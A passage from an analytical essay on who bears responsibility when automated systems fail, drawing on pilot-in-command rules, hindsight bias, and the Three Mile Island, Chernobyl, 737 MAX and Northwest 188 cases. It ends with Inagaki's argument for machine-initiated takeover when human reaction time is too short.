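Dozens of people contribute to a single flight, including designers, mechanics, dispatchers, controllers and the officials who approved the aircraft. After an accident, each can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented it. If everyone is partly responsible and no one has to answer for the accident, victims may face what philosophers call a responsibility gap. A rule that names one responsible person in advance prevents this. Under US flight rules, that person is the pilot in command. Pritchett pointed out in the talk covered by Aerospace America that this holds even when the pilot is operating the aircraft remotely.

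The rule is also useful before anything goes wrong. When a storm closes the destination airport, a dispatcher, a controller and a first officer may each want something different. If everybody knows who decides, they lose less time arguing and know whom to tell when they notice a problem.

However, naming one person as responsible can make the others careless. The FAA working group describes how regulators approve less precise equipment, or equipment with a lower level of design assurance, when they can assume that pilots will compensate. For example, a crew may check on a map that the aircraft is within 1,000 feet of its true position at the start of the takeoff roll, whereas better equipment would update the position automatically. Some of the holding patterns stored in flight management systems are wrong, and the industry expects pilots to verify the one they select, though the correct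 information may be on a different chart from the one they are using. Whoever maintains the database of patterns has less reason to correct it if the pilot is held responsible for flying the wrong one.

A defender can reply that making one person finally responsible was never meant to excuse anyone else. Hospitals put one nurse in charge of a patient without excusing the pharmacist who sends up the wrong drug, and the inquiry into the Dryden crash found fault with the airline and the regulator even though the captain was in command. This reply is logically sound, and it means the argument supports making one person the first to answer, but not the only one. Whether the others actually have to answer depends on how thorough investigators and courts are.

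### Someone who must answer has a reason to take care

Holding people responsible gives them an incentive to prevent failures. Writers on automation rarely spell out this argument, perhaps because it seems obvious. A captain who will have to explain a fuel shortage has a reason to check the fuel and to refuse when the company wants to leave with too little. An operator who won't be held responsible has one less reason to refuse under pressure.

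The additional motive may be small for an airline crew, since they would be in any crash. It should matter more for a remote pilot or an engineer in a distant control room, who can make a fatal mistake without being hurt. If so, the argument becomes more important as automation moves operators further from the danger.

But people can't keep their attention on a screen just because they have a good reason to. Pritchett said that humans are poor monitors, citing a 1951 report by the National Research Council. The accident record of airline pilots, who have about as much final responsibility as any operator, is consistent with this. The FAA group found that pilots were out of the control loop, and unprepared to take over, in more than half of the accidents it reviewed. In about a quarter, they were overconfident in the automation and in some cases reluctant to intervene. Some pilots said they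 lacked confidence in their own flying and felt more comfortable leaving the situation to the automation.

Lackman and Söderlund cite an experiment that suggests a better way to keep people alert. Lin and colleagues had 20 engineering students run a simulated nuclear control room at various levels of automation. The students understood the situation best when the system made them take part in decisions, and less well when it decided for them. Very low automation could also reduce their understanding, probably because it kept them too busy to think. The result fits Billings's advice to give pilots real tasks, though the participants were students rather than licensed operators.

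The rest of the incentive argument concerns deliberate choices, such as whether to sleep before a shift, read the manual, question a strange instruction or refuse an order. Responsibility could plausibly affect all of these, though the evidence from ordinary flights is mixed. An approach is "unstabilised" when the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise off target late in the descent. Under airline procedures, crews are generally supposed to abandon such an approach and go around, but the audit data in the FAA report show that they did so in only 3 per cent of cases. They landed safely in the other 97 per cent, and 87 per cent of all unstabilised approaches ended in landings within every limit. Of the go-arounds, 98 per cent broke some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flap setting.

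This may have been recklessness by people who knew they would have to answer for an accident, but it could equally have been good judgement, given how untidy the go-arounds were. Either way, being responsible for the outcome did not make crews follow the cautious rule, and it may have encouraged them to rely on their own estimate of how the landing would turn out. Experiments that vary accountability directly are a better test of the incentive than accident files or audits.

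A captain also needs more than a motive to refuse an order, as the pressures on the captain at Dryden showed. Airlines have to protect captains who refuse if they want captains to treat their responsibility as a reason to do so.

### Responsibility gives operators a claim to authority

Billings argued that pilots have a right to command because they are responsible for the flight. This can be read as a warning to operators not to give up that responsibility. A captain who must answer for the flight can demand an override, a clearer display or a say in the procedures. A captain without that responsibility would have to show, for each function, that a person does it better than the machine, which would become harder as the machine improved.

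Nuclear power shows how far operators' authority can shrink. Lackman and Söderlund report that since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the industry has tended to automate more and to give operators fewer ways to stop automatic safety functions. At the Swedish plant they visited, humans could not intervene in most safety functions. The staff could influence the closing of the valves that isolate the reactor, but only if the sensors showed certain conditions.

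Pilots don't seem to think that responsibility entitles them to override everything. Tenney and colleagues surveyed 132 pilots of the three most advanced airliners then in service, the Airbus A320, the Boeing 747-400 and the Douglas MD-11. The survey had 13 pairs of opposed statements, one human-centred and one favouring full automation. Pilots marked their position on each pair on a five-point scale, where 5 was the human-centred end. The table gives some of the results.

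| Question | Average score (5 = human-centred) |
|---|---|
| The pilot will still be responsible for flying the aircraft in future | 4.9 |
| Training should start with the basic aircraft, before its automation | 4.05 |
| New automation should assist pilots in solving problems, not solve them automatically | 3.86 |
| The biggest obstacle to total flight safety is system design, not pilot performance | 2.61 |
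| All the questions together | 3.53 |

The near-unanimous answer on responsibility is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers asked pilots to predict whether they would be "responsible for flying the aircraft", which could equally mean having the job or answering for the result, and did not ask whether the arrangement was fair. The same pilots also leaned towards naming pilot performance as the main obstacle to safety. The researchers thought a familiar statistic attributing two-thirds of accidents to pilot error might have influenced them.

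Pilots of different aircraft disagreed on whether automation should physically prevent a pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits or only warn the crew. Boeing and Douglas pilots leaned toward a warning, averaging 3.45 and 3.59. A320 pilots leaned toward prevention, averaging 2.67, and their own aircraft works that way. According to the National Academies, an A320 crew can override that protection only by turning off certain flight control computers. Familiarity may explain the A320 pilots' preference. The comparison between groups is rough, because the respondents were paid volunteers and the Douglas pilots were about ten years older than the others. Still, the A320 pilots evidently saw no contradiction in expecting to stay responsible while accepting a limit they could not easily override.

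The pilots surveyed wanted automation they could understand at least as much as automation that obeyed them. When they ranked eleven qualities of good automation, "subordinate" came sixth, behind dependable, predictable, simple, comprehensible and informative. It came eighth for trustworthy automation. The pilots also saw as much promise in sharing a task with automation as in handing it over completely, and they had fewer concerns about sharing.

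The claim that operators need authority is compatible with automatic limits on the controls if it covers the decisions operators answer for and not every movement of the controls. When US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009, the captain decided to ditch in the Hudson, which investigators judged the most survivable choice. They also found that the A320's protection against flying at too steep an angle to the airflow had helped. That protection limited how the captain could handle the aircraft, but he still had authority over where to land.

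Responsibility still gives operators only a claim on employers and designers, who can ignore it. The nuclear technicians in the double bind had plenty of responsibility, but it did not give them the authority to depart from a bad procedure. An operator in that position would be better off with less responsibility unless the people who control the design are willing to listen.

### A permanent duty to answer, with blame only for avoidable fault

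The five arguments lend more support to a limited form of human responsibility than to the idea that an operator is at fault whenever something goes wrong, which they support only weakly. In this limited form, one identified person has a duty, whenever the system is running, to oversee it, to intervene when able, and to account afterwards for what they saw, decided and did. That person can hand the duty to a qualified colleague, for example at a change of shift, but not to a machine.

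On this view, the operator is to blame only if a competent person with the same information, time and controls would have acted differently, or if the operator caused their own incapacity.

International guidance for nuclear plants offers a case where people can be answerable without being to blame. As Lackman and Söderlund describe it, automatic safety systems must handle foreseen emergencies without help for the first 30 minutes, so that operators don't jump to conclusions and make things worse. During that time the operators must still be able to follow what the systems are doing. They have a duty to watch and will have to say later what they saw, but it would make no sense to blame them for a valve they had no means of stopping. Once the half hour is over and the situation calls for a decision, they can be at fault for making it badly.

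The same test applies to delays. The Forsmark operators took 22 minutes to reconnect the diesel generators while some of their instruments were not working, and a critic would need to show that a competent crew could have done it sooner. A crew that knew the power was out and did nothing for hours would find its delay much harder to justify.

This position keeps most of the stronger one's advantages. Someone is still present who must act when the designers' assumptions fail, and everyone knows who will have to explain what happened. Operators also still have an incentive to take care, because the prospect of blame can only influence what a person could have done differently. Punishing them for anything else adds no useful incentive and gives them a reason to withhold information they are supposed to report. Operators may even gain a stronger claim to authority, since an airline that wants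 a captain to answer for a decision has to provide the information and controls needed to make it.

A drawback of this position is that some disasters will have no guilty operator, and perhaps no guilty person. Relatives who wanted a culprit may instead get a full explanation from someone who did nothing wrong. The position also relies on investigators to judge what the operator could have avoided in their situation at the time, although the investigators already know how the event ended.

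## The case that blaming the operator is often too easy

Anyone who judges an operator after an accident already knows how the event ended, which makes the operator's mistakes look more obvious than they were. This is one reason why many human-factors researchers distrust a verdict of operator error. Set out as premises and a conclusion, their argument runs:

1. An operator deserves blame for an accident only if he or she had a fair chance to prevent it.
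2. A fair chance requires effective authority: information, time, skill and working controls.
3. Bad design, poor training or an event that lasts only seconds can remove that chance while leaving the operator formally in command.
4. Therefore, an accident that happens under an operator's command does not by itself show that the operator was at fault.

The conclusion is modest, since it allows that the operator may have been at fault. Few people would reject the opening premise, which restates Aristotle's conditions of control and knowledge. The main disagreement is about how often bad design or lack of time leaves the operator no real chance to avoid a mistake. The usual statistics on human error don't settle this, because they count mistakes without recording whether anyone could reasonably have avoided them.

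Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied the argument to time. An operator who fails to notice a critical fact, misunderstands it, or fails to foresee its consequences may face legal accusations. But an operator who gets all of this right can still run out of time. If an "extremely short time allowance" prevented someone from deciding and acting, they wrote, it may not be wise to blame that person merely because they had full authority. This covers only one of the conditions for a fair chance, since people can have hours to act and still lack the information they need.

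### Why investigators stop at the operator

In 1947, investigators attributed a number of American military air crashes to pilot error because the aircraft were flyable, other pilots flew them successfully, and the instruments had shown what the pilot needed to know. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied how pilots used those cockpits. According to Woods and Cook, Fitts and Jones found that pilots fairly often misread an instrument or moved the wrong control, especially when busy, and that the cockpit layout made particular mistakes likely. Pilots usually caught the mistake in time, and it led to a crash only in combination with something else. Redesigning the displays and controls changed how well pilots performed, which dismissing the pilots who crashed could not have done.

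Woods and Cook think most searches for a cause still follow the 1947 pattern. People work back from the accident and stop when they reach someone who could have acted differently, usually the operator, who was the last person to touch the system. They are often right that the accident would not have happened if the operator had acted differently. But accidents in complex systems usually need several failures, each necessary and none sufficient alone. The same claim is then true of the designer, the trainer and the manager, so singling out the operator needs some further reason.

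The psychologist James Reason used the term "latent failures" for problems that are present long before an accident. A confusing panel, a missing instruction or a known defect that nobody repaired can sit in a system for years until something triggers it. In Reason's view, operators tend to be "the inheritors of system defects" rather than the main instigators of an accident.

Hindsight makes latent faults harder to see. Hindsight bias is the tendency to regard an outcome as more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by describing historical events and asking participants how likely each possible ending had been. Those who knew an ending rated it as more likely than those who did not, even though he had asked them to ignore what they knew. Warning people about the bias does not remove it. People who know an outcome also overestimate what others knew at the time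 and misremember what they themselves knew.

Outcome bias is the related tendency to judge a decision by its result. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked anaesthetists to assess accounts of patient care that were identical except for what happened to the patient. The anaesthetists consistently rated the care as substandard when the patient was harmed and as up to standard when the outcome was neutral. Their expertise evidently did not protect them from the bias, which is worrying because inquiries rely on such experts. Such experiments show that people judge too harshly in general, but they cannot show that a particular harsh judgement is wrong.

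Designers have their own reasons to blame only the operator. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) paraphrased designers' responses to their evidence that crews could not follow what the automation was doing. Some replied that the system had "performed as designed", or that the human behaviour was erratic. Others cited real constraints such as cost, time pressure and compatibility with older aircraft. Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually make up for clumsy automation with workarounds, house rules and warnings to one another. This keeps the accident rate low but hides the flaw, and a crew that fails can look worse than the others that coped.

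The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the result. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish allowed that this may happen by design or without anybody planning it. But before applying the term to an accident, one must establish that the operator's control was limited, and the parties usually disagree about that.

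### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped from the reactor through it for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The operators believed it had closed and did not heed other indications that it was open.

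The emergency cooling system started automatically. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit, and their training had conditioned them to keep the system from filling with water. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was out of water for long periods and suffered severe damage. If they had left the flow alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

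More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Lit alarms were common there, and a shift supervisor told the President's Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off their scales, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and then jammed. The panel showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but nothing on it directly indicated that this combination meant the water was turning to steam.

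That summer, staff investigators at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that human error had almost certainly caused the most serious part of the accident. They argued that the equipment and emergency procedures would have been adequate if the operators had let them work. Time's *Human error is to blame* predicted that the findings would be some comfort to the people who design and build reactors. It also reported the most damaging point against the operators, that they had refused to believe instruments showing that the core was getting dangerously hot.

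The President's Commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, published its findings in October. The commissioners accepted that the incident would have been insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but they denied that this explained its fundamental causes. They found the operators' training greatly deficient. The written procedures were so confusing that they could be read as instructions to do what the operators did.

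Three people had also seen the danger. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the regulator and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority raised similar concerns, but none of this reached the operators.

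Hindsight can be unfair to managers as well. The memorandum stands out because the accident happened, and nobody has counted the memoranda that warned of accidents that never happened. But these warnings followed a real event and came from three organisations, so it is much harder to argue that they look important only in hindsight.

Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, studied the first 150 minutes of the accident for the regulator. They built a full-scale mock-up of the control room from 280 photographs and had the crew on duty during the accident walk through their actions. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 26 per cent of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels. They spent 5 per cent of their training time on simulators, the best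 way to practise diagnosis, yet the company's training fully met government standards.

Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors were "not due to operator deficiencies" and claimed to agree fully with the President's Commission. But the Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, and explained why the operators had acted as they did. The Commission's position is easier to defend, because evidence that a control room makes an error likely doesn't show that the people in it contributed nothing. GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, reviewed eight inquiries into the accident in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found that most blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures.

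The Davis-Besse crew's response in 1977 gives some idea of what other trained operators would have done at Three Mile Island. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. For the first twenty minutes, the two crews responded in virtually the same way. Then Derivan realised what was happening, and his crew closed a second valve that blocked the leak. So trained people were likely to make the early mistake, but they could also recover from it. Derivan's reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, which made the consequences much milder. At Three Mile Island, the supervisors and engineers who took charge later also had difficulty working out what was wrong. The operators there had plenty of time, but their instruments and training misled them.

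### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was a type called the RBMK. In some conditions, its nuclear reaction sped up when the cooling water turned to steam. Its control rods were also flawed. They had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. If operators inserted many rods at once from near the top, the graphite first pushed water out of the lower core and briefly increased the reaction there. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore raise the power before lowering it.

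The crew were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The regional grid still needed the plant's output, so the test slipped into the night shift. Shortly after midnight, the reactor's power fell almost to zero. To raise it, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, and they ended up running the reactor well below the power planned for the test. They knew for nearly an hour that conditions were not as planned. About half a minute after the test began, one of them pressed the shutdown button, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

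In August 1986, the Soviet delegation explained the Chernobyl accident to a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group then issued its report, INSAG-1. According to Nuclear Engineering International, INSAG-1 adopted the position of the delegation's head, Valery Legasov, that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have turned the reactor's design drawbacks into a disaster. An IAEA safety analyst had already told reporters that the accident "certainly was human error", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

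This reasoning matches the regulator's at Three Mile Island and has the same weakness. The violations could hardly have destroyed a reactor that became less active when its water boiled and shut down when someone pressed the shutdown button. If neither the violations nor the design would have been enough alone, Legasov's claim gives no reason to blame the operators first.

The Soviet experts told the meeting that major design deficiencies had combined with human error, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed*. In the Los Angeles Times (1986), a participant named Marshall, the head of the British electricity board, said that a designer should present the operator with "the most modest challenge possible" and that Chernobyl's designer had failed to do so. Over the following years, experts changed how much weight they gave to each cause and learned more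 about the rods.

INSAG published its revised report, INSAG-7, after a Soviet commission had reviewed the evidence and put the main emphasis on the reactor's design and inadequate operating documents. INSAG withdrew some of its charges against the operators. For example, the rules had not forbidden them to run the reactor at such low power. Soviet engineers had observed the effect of the control rods' graphite sections at another plant in 1983, but nobody had made sure the Chernobyl operators understood that an emergency shutdown, their last safeguard, might make things worse.

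The operators had still broken a rule by leaving too few rods in the core, but they had poor information about this too. No instrument continuously showed the number of rods, and a computer needed several minutes to calculate it. Their instructions also did not explain that this number affected whether the reactor could shut down safely.

INSAG-7 still treats the operators' conduct as an important part of the Chernobyl accident, though it is sometimes read as clearing them. It sets that conduct among failings that ran through the whole Soviet nuclear industry. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the IAEA states that INSAG stands by the general conclusions of INSAG-1 about the causes, while adding what had since come to light.

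Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior officer at the plant that night, went further than INSAG and attributed the accident entirely to design. He had spent four years in prison for his part in it. In *How it was*, Dyatlov (1991) argued that the operators had been singled out unfairly, and he later objected in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 was still wrong about how the cooling water behaved. He knew the reactor well but had an obvious interest in clearing himself. His account explains why the operators didn't expect an explosion, but it does much less to explain why they continued a test whose planned conditions they could not meet, when they could have stopped it at any time during that hour.

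### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, the aircraft's nose tended to rise too far in certain conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The aircraft had a sensor on each side that measured the angle between wing and airflow, but MCAS used only one of them and did not compare the two readings.

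On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high, causing trouble before MCAS did anything. Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstructed the flight from the pilots' side in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, warning that the aircraft was about to stall, and it kept shaking for the rest of the flight. The two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and the crew had to work out which side was right. They then raised the flaps, as crews normally do after takeoff, which armed MCAS, a system they did not know existed.

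Pulling back on the column stops the stabiliser if a faulty autopilot is pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to push the nose down even when the pilot was pulling back. A pilot who couldn't tell which system was pushing the nose down couldn't know whether pulling would help. The captain countered MCAS with a switch on the column more than 20 times in about six minutes. He then handed over to the first officer, apparently without explaining what he had been doing. The first officer did not counter MCAS enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea less than twelve minutes after takeoff.

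The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 about six minutes after takeoff, had more guidance than the Lion Air pilots. After the Lion Air accident, the US regulator had issued instructions to disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The engines stayed near takeoff thrust, and the growing speed made it very hard to turn the stabiliser's manual wheel. The flight data showed the motor working again about half a minute before the crash, probably because the crew had reconnected it. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

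Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told reporters in April 2019 that crews had in some cases not completely followed the procedures. The company had also relied on pilots when it assessed the design. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing followed guidance from the regulator in assuming that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and carry out the procedure they had memorised. On that basis it classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two grades below catastrophic.

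Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so its pilots did not face a shaking control column or conflicting airspeed readings. The NTSB did not specify how many seconds "immediately" meant. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the official guidance allowed four seconds, and that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator.

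A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same faulty reading, and landed safely. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched the motor off, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. That crew also had an extra pilot in the cockpit. Muilenburg's point about procedures is therefore partly right, since the procedure could save the aircraft. However, the NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently, and that none of them, including the crew that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing's assumption about how trained pilots would respond was therefore a poor basis for the design.

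None of this clears the accident pilots. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised that the board had not analysed their actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. In 2022, the NTSB objected when Ethiopian investigators proposed to attribute the crash of flight 302 to MCAS alone. It agreed that MCAS was a cause, but held that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures then in force. This objection is consistent with the NTSB's criticism that Boeing had expected too much of pilots. A manufacturer must plan for the range of ways in which competent crews are likely to react, and some crews within that range will still do worse than others.

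### Northwest flight 188 and the charge of making excuses

On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines A320 flying from San Diego to Minneapolis was out of radio contact for an hour and 17 minutes and flew more than 100 miles past its destination. Controllers feared a hijacking. The pilots noticed where they were only after a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. They told investigators that they had been using their laptops and discussing the airline's new crew-scheduling system. They turned back and landed safely.

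The aircraft was working properly. The pilots had the destination on their displays, working radios and more than an hour to check them. The NTSB attributed the event to their failure to monitor the radio, the instruments and the flight's progress after unrelated conversation and activities distracted them. The regulator revoked their licences within a week.

Outcome bias can't explain this judgement, because there was no bad outcome. Nor were the pilots taking the blame for a failed machine. Most people would say they neglected their job, and it is hard to see how a deeper investigation could change that.

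One could still explain what happened by pointing to the system's design. The autopilot flies the cruise so reliably that crews have little to do except monitor it, which people do poorly. The airline had introduced a scheduling system that its pilots found confusing. Controllers were slow to recognise that they had lost contact. Some of this gives the industry good reason to change its equipment and procedures. But if these facts also excused the pilots, almost nothing an operator did could count as negligence.

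Woods and Cook explain errors using the idea of local rationality, which holds that people's actions usually make sense given what they know, where their attention is and which goals they are trying to balance. This is a good rule for investigators, who otherwise tend to give up and call the behaviour erratic. But explaining why somebody did something doesn't settle whether they should have known better. The Northwest pilots' behaviour also made sense from their point of view, since they wanted to understand the new schedules and believed the flight was going well.

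Defenders of manufacturers can take the reply further. Designers also inherit defects, work to deadlines and depend on what other people tell them. If latent faults from further up the organisation excuse the operator, then budgets and schedules excuse the designer, and the legislature's failure to provide enough staff excuses the regulator. Anyone who wants to hold Boeing or the Soviet reactor designers to account has to accept that people under pressure can still be at fault, including operators.

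Woods and Cook could answer that they never proposed excusing every operator. They want "human error" to be the starting point of an investigation, and their main aim is to prevent the next accident, for which blame is often useless. The reply is still right that a lawyer or a union can use their work to present a list of contributing factors as if its length were a defence.

### A test that separates the cases

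How much time operators had is not enough to show whether they were negligent. The operators at Three Mile Island had more time than the Northwest pilots, yet they have a much better excuse. Asking whether someone made a mistake, or whether there is a design explanation, doesn't help either, because the answer is yes in every case.

The standard of a competent person in the same position is more useful. Reason recommended checking it with a "substitution test", which he credited to the psychologist Neil Johnston. The test is to imagine someone of the same profession and comparable training in the person's place, and ask whether the substitute would probably have done the same. If so, blaming the original person makes little sense. To cover Aristotle's drunkard, we must also ask whether the operators knowingly gave up something they needed, such as attention or a safety margin. If they did,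 lacking it is no excuse.

The table applies both questions to the four cases, with the two 737 MAX flights on separate rows.

| Case | What the operators lacked | Did they knowingly give it up? | What is known about peers | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A true valve reading and training for small leaks | No | The Davis-Besse crew made the same error, then corrected it | Little |
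| Chernobyl | Knowledge that the shutdown could raise the power | No, but they did give up a safety margin | No close comparison | Some, for the risk they took |
| Lion Air 610 | Any knowledge of MCAS, and a clear diagnosis | No | The previous crew recovered, with a third pilot present | Little |
| Ethiopian 302 | Time, and a clear order of priorities among the alarms | No | No later crew faced the same fault | Disputed |
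| Northwest 188 | Attention | Yes | Crews routinely complete such flights | Clear |

Chernobyl is the hardest case to place, because the operators' fault does not match the harm. Suppose a speeding driver brakes for a bend, and the brake pedal makes the car accelerate. The driver is to blame for speeding, and would perhaps be to blame for an ordinary skid, but not for the acceleration. The Chernobyl operators took risks with a reactor they knew to be in an unplanned state. They could have foreseen a failed test or a damaged plant, but they had no reason to expect the shutdown button to help destroy the reactor.

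Three Mile Island and Lion Air show that one crew's success does not prove another crew was at fault. If only one crew in ten would have recovered, the nine that failed were performing normally, and the designer should not have counted on a recovery. In each case there is only one comparison crew, and it faced somewhat easier circumstances. When evidence about peers is that thin, the operator should get the benefit of the doubt. The manufacturer can usually run more tests, but the crew cannot repeat the flight, and no pilot survived either 737 MAX accident to explain what he had seen.

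Investigators can get better evidence by putting other crews in a simulator, as long as those crews aren't told what is about to fail and they face everything the original crew faced. Boeing's simulator sessions for MCAS did not meet this standard, because the pilots felt the stabiliser move without any false stall warnings.

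## The case for letting the machine take over when time is short

If most competent crews could not have reacted in time, it is fair to excuse the crew that failed, but excusing them does not make the next flight safer. Toshiyuki Inagaki thinks that when people are likely to be too slow, the machine should act without waiting for them, even though this breaks the rule that the human must be in command.

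Inagaki and Sheridan admit that a machine-initiated takeover breaks Billings's rule that the human must be in command. A pilot who switches on an autopilot stays in command in Billings's sense, because the pilot decided to hand over control. In a machine-initiated takeover, the machine's program determines whether and when it takes control, so for a while the human is not in command. Inagaki and Sheridan still argue that such takeovers may be indispensable and that human-centred automation should allow them.

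### Authority that changes with the situation

Inagaki first worked on this problem for large industrial plants. *Situation-adaptive degree of automation for system safety* (Inagaki, 1993) analyses emergencies in which either the operator or a computer could respond to an alarm. His 1995 analysis covers supervisory control in general and allows for operators who ignore a true alarm because they distrust the warning system, or who misread the state of the plant and do the wrong thing. It also accounts for how the process behaves over time, which determines how long a mistake can last before it does serious damage.

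Inagaki concluded from this that no fixed division of work between human and computer is best in every situation, so the division should change with the situation. This counts equally against a rule that always favours the operator and one that always favours the computer. The 1993 paper uses "responsibility allocation" as another name for the degree of automation, so the conclusion is about who carries out a function, not who must answer for it afterwards.

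In 1988, the engineer William Rouse gave a simpler reason for letting machines initiate help, which Inagaki quotes with approval. People need help most when they are overloaded, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for switching it on. Someone with enough attention to instruct and monitor an automated aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

Laboratory results on this are mixed. In the studies Inagaki reviewed, Harris and colleagues found that when workload could change abruptly, people gained less from automation they had to switch on themselves. Tired participants were also less likely to switch it on when they were supposed to. But Hancock and colleagues found that participants managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to automate, and Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer chose for them. All of these studies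 had people doing several tasks at once, so they are better evidence about attention than about emergencies that last a second or two.

The FAA's design standard takes the opposite position. It requires automated systems to keep the user in command because the user is ultimately responsible and automation can fail, the same two reasons that Billings gave. The first reason is the premise in dispute. The second is a good reason, but people fail too, so designers choosing between human and machine need to know how often each fails in a given situation and how serious the failures are.

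### An engine failure during takeoff

Inagaki made this comparison for an engine that fails on the takeoff roll. Before takeoff, the crew work out a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other factors. If an engine fails below V1, they should stop, but once they have reached V1, they should take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to apply it, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure.

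In the model, the engine alert can be false. The pilot may judge it true, judge it false, or hesitate. A pilot who hesitates then either trusts the alert and treats the engine as failed, or distrusts it and treats the engine as working. Wrong decisions have different consequences. The crew may abort the takeoff unnecessarily, take off when they should have stopped and have to dump fuel before an emergency landing, or try to stop too late and run off the end of the runway. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert for a pilot and for an automated system, and found that which one does better depends on when the alert comes.

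| When the alert comes | Who can begin stopping by V1 | Lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Both | Pilot |
| Shortly before V1 | The pilot too, but only without hesitating | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1 | Only the automated system | Depends on the circumstances |
| Even closer to V1 | Neither | Automated system |

The pilot presumably does better early on because a pilot can reject a false alert, and at that speed a moment's delay does little harm. In the last phase it is too late to stop, so continuing is always the right decision, and a pilot can only make things worse by hesitating or braking.

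A better display might let the pilot keep authority. Existing displays reported an engine failure and left the pilot to work out whether to stop or continue. In Inagaki's model, a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" makes the pilot as good as the automated system in the last phase. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested such a display in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. It helped people decide correctly, but some overruns still occurred when the humans had full authority. None occurred when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff. Inagaki doesn't report the number of overruns, so we can't tell how often the display failed to prevent one.

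### Warning the driver or braking for the driver

Car drivers have even less time than pilots and usually much less training. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who has not yet braked when the car in front brakes hard. The computer in the driver's car could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

In their notation, U means the traffic situation is unsafe and S means it is safe. A means the driver is taking the necessary action, here braking, and NA means the driver is taking no action. Letters in quotation marks stand for what the computer concludes, which may be wrong. The vertical bar means "given that", so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies the situation as unsafe when it really is. IA means the driver initiates the necessary action, so P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver responds to a warning in time.

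The computer checks the traffic first. Only if it classifies the situation as unsafe does it check whether the driver is braking, and it intervenes only if it detects no braking. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in the two checks are independent, so they can multiply the probabilities. When the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking, a warning prevents the accident with probability

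P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

and automatic braking prevents it with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

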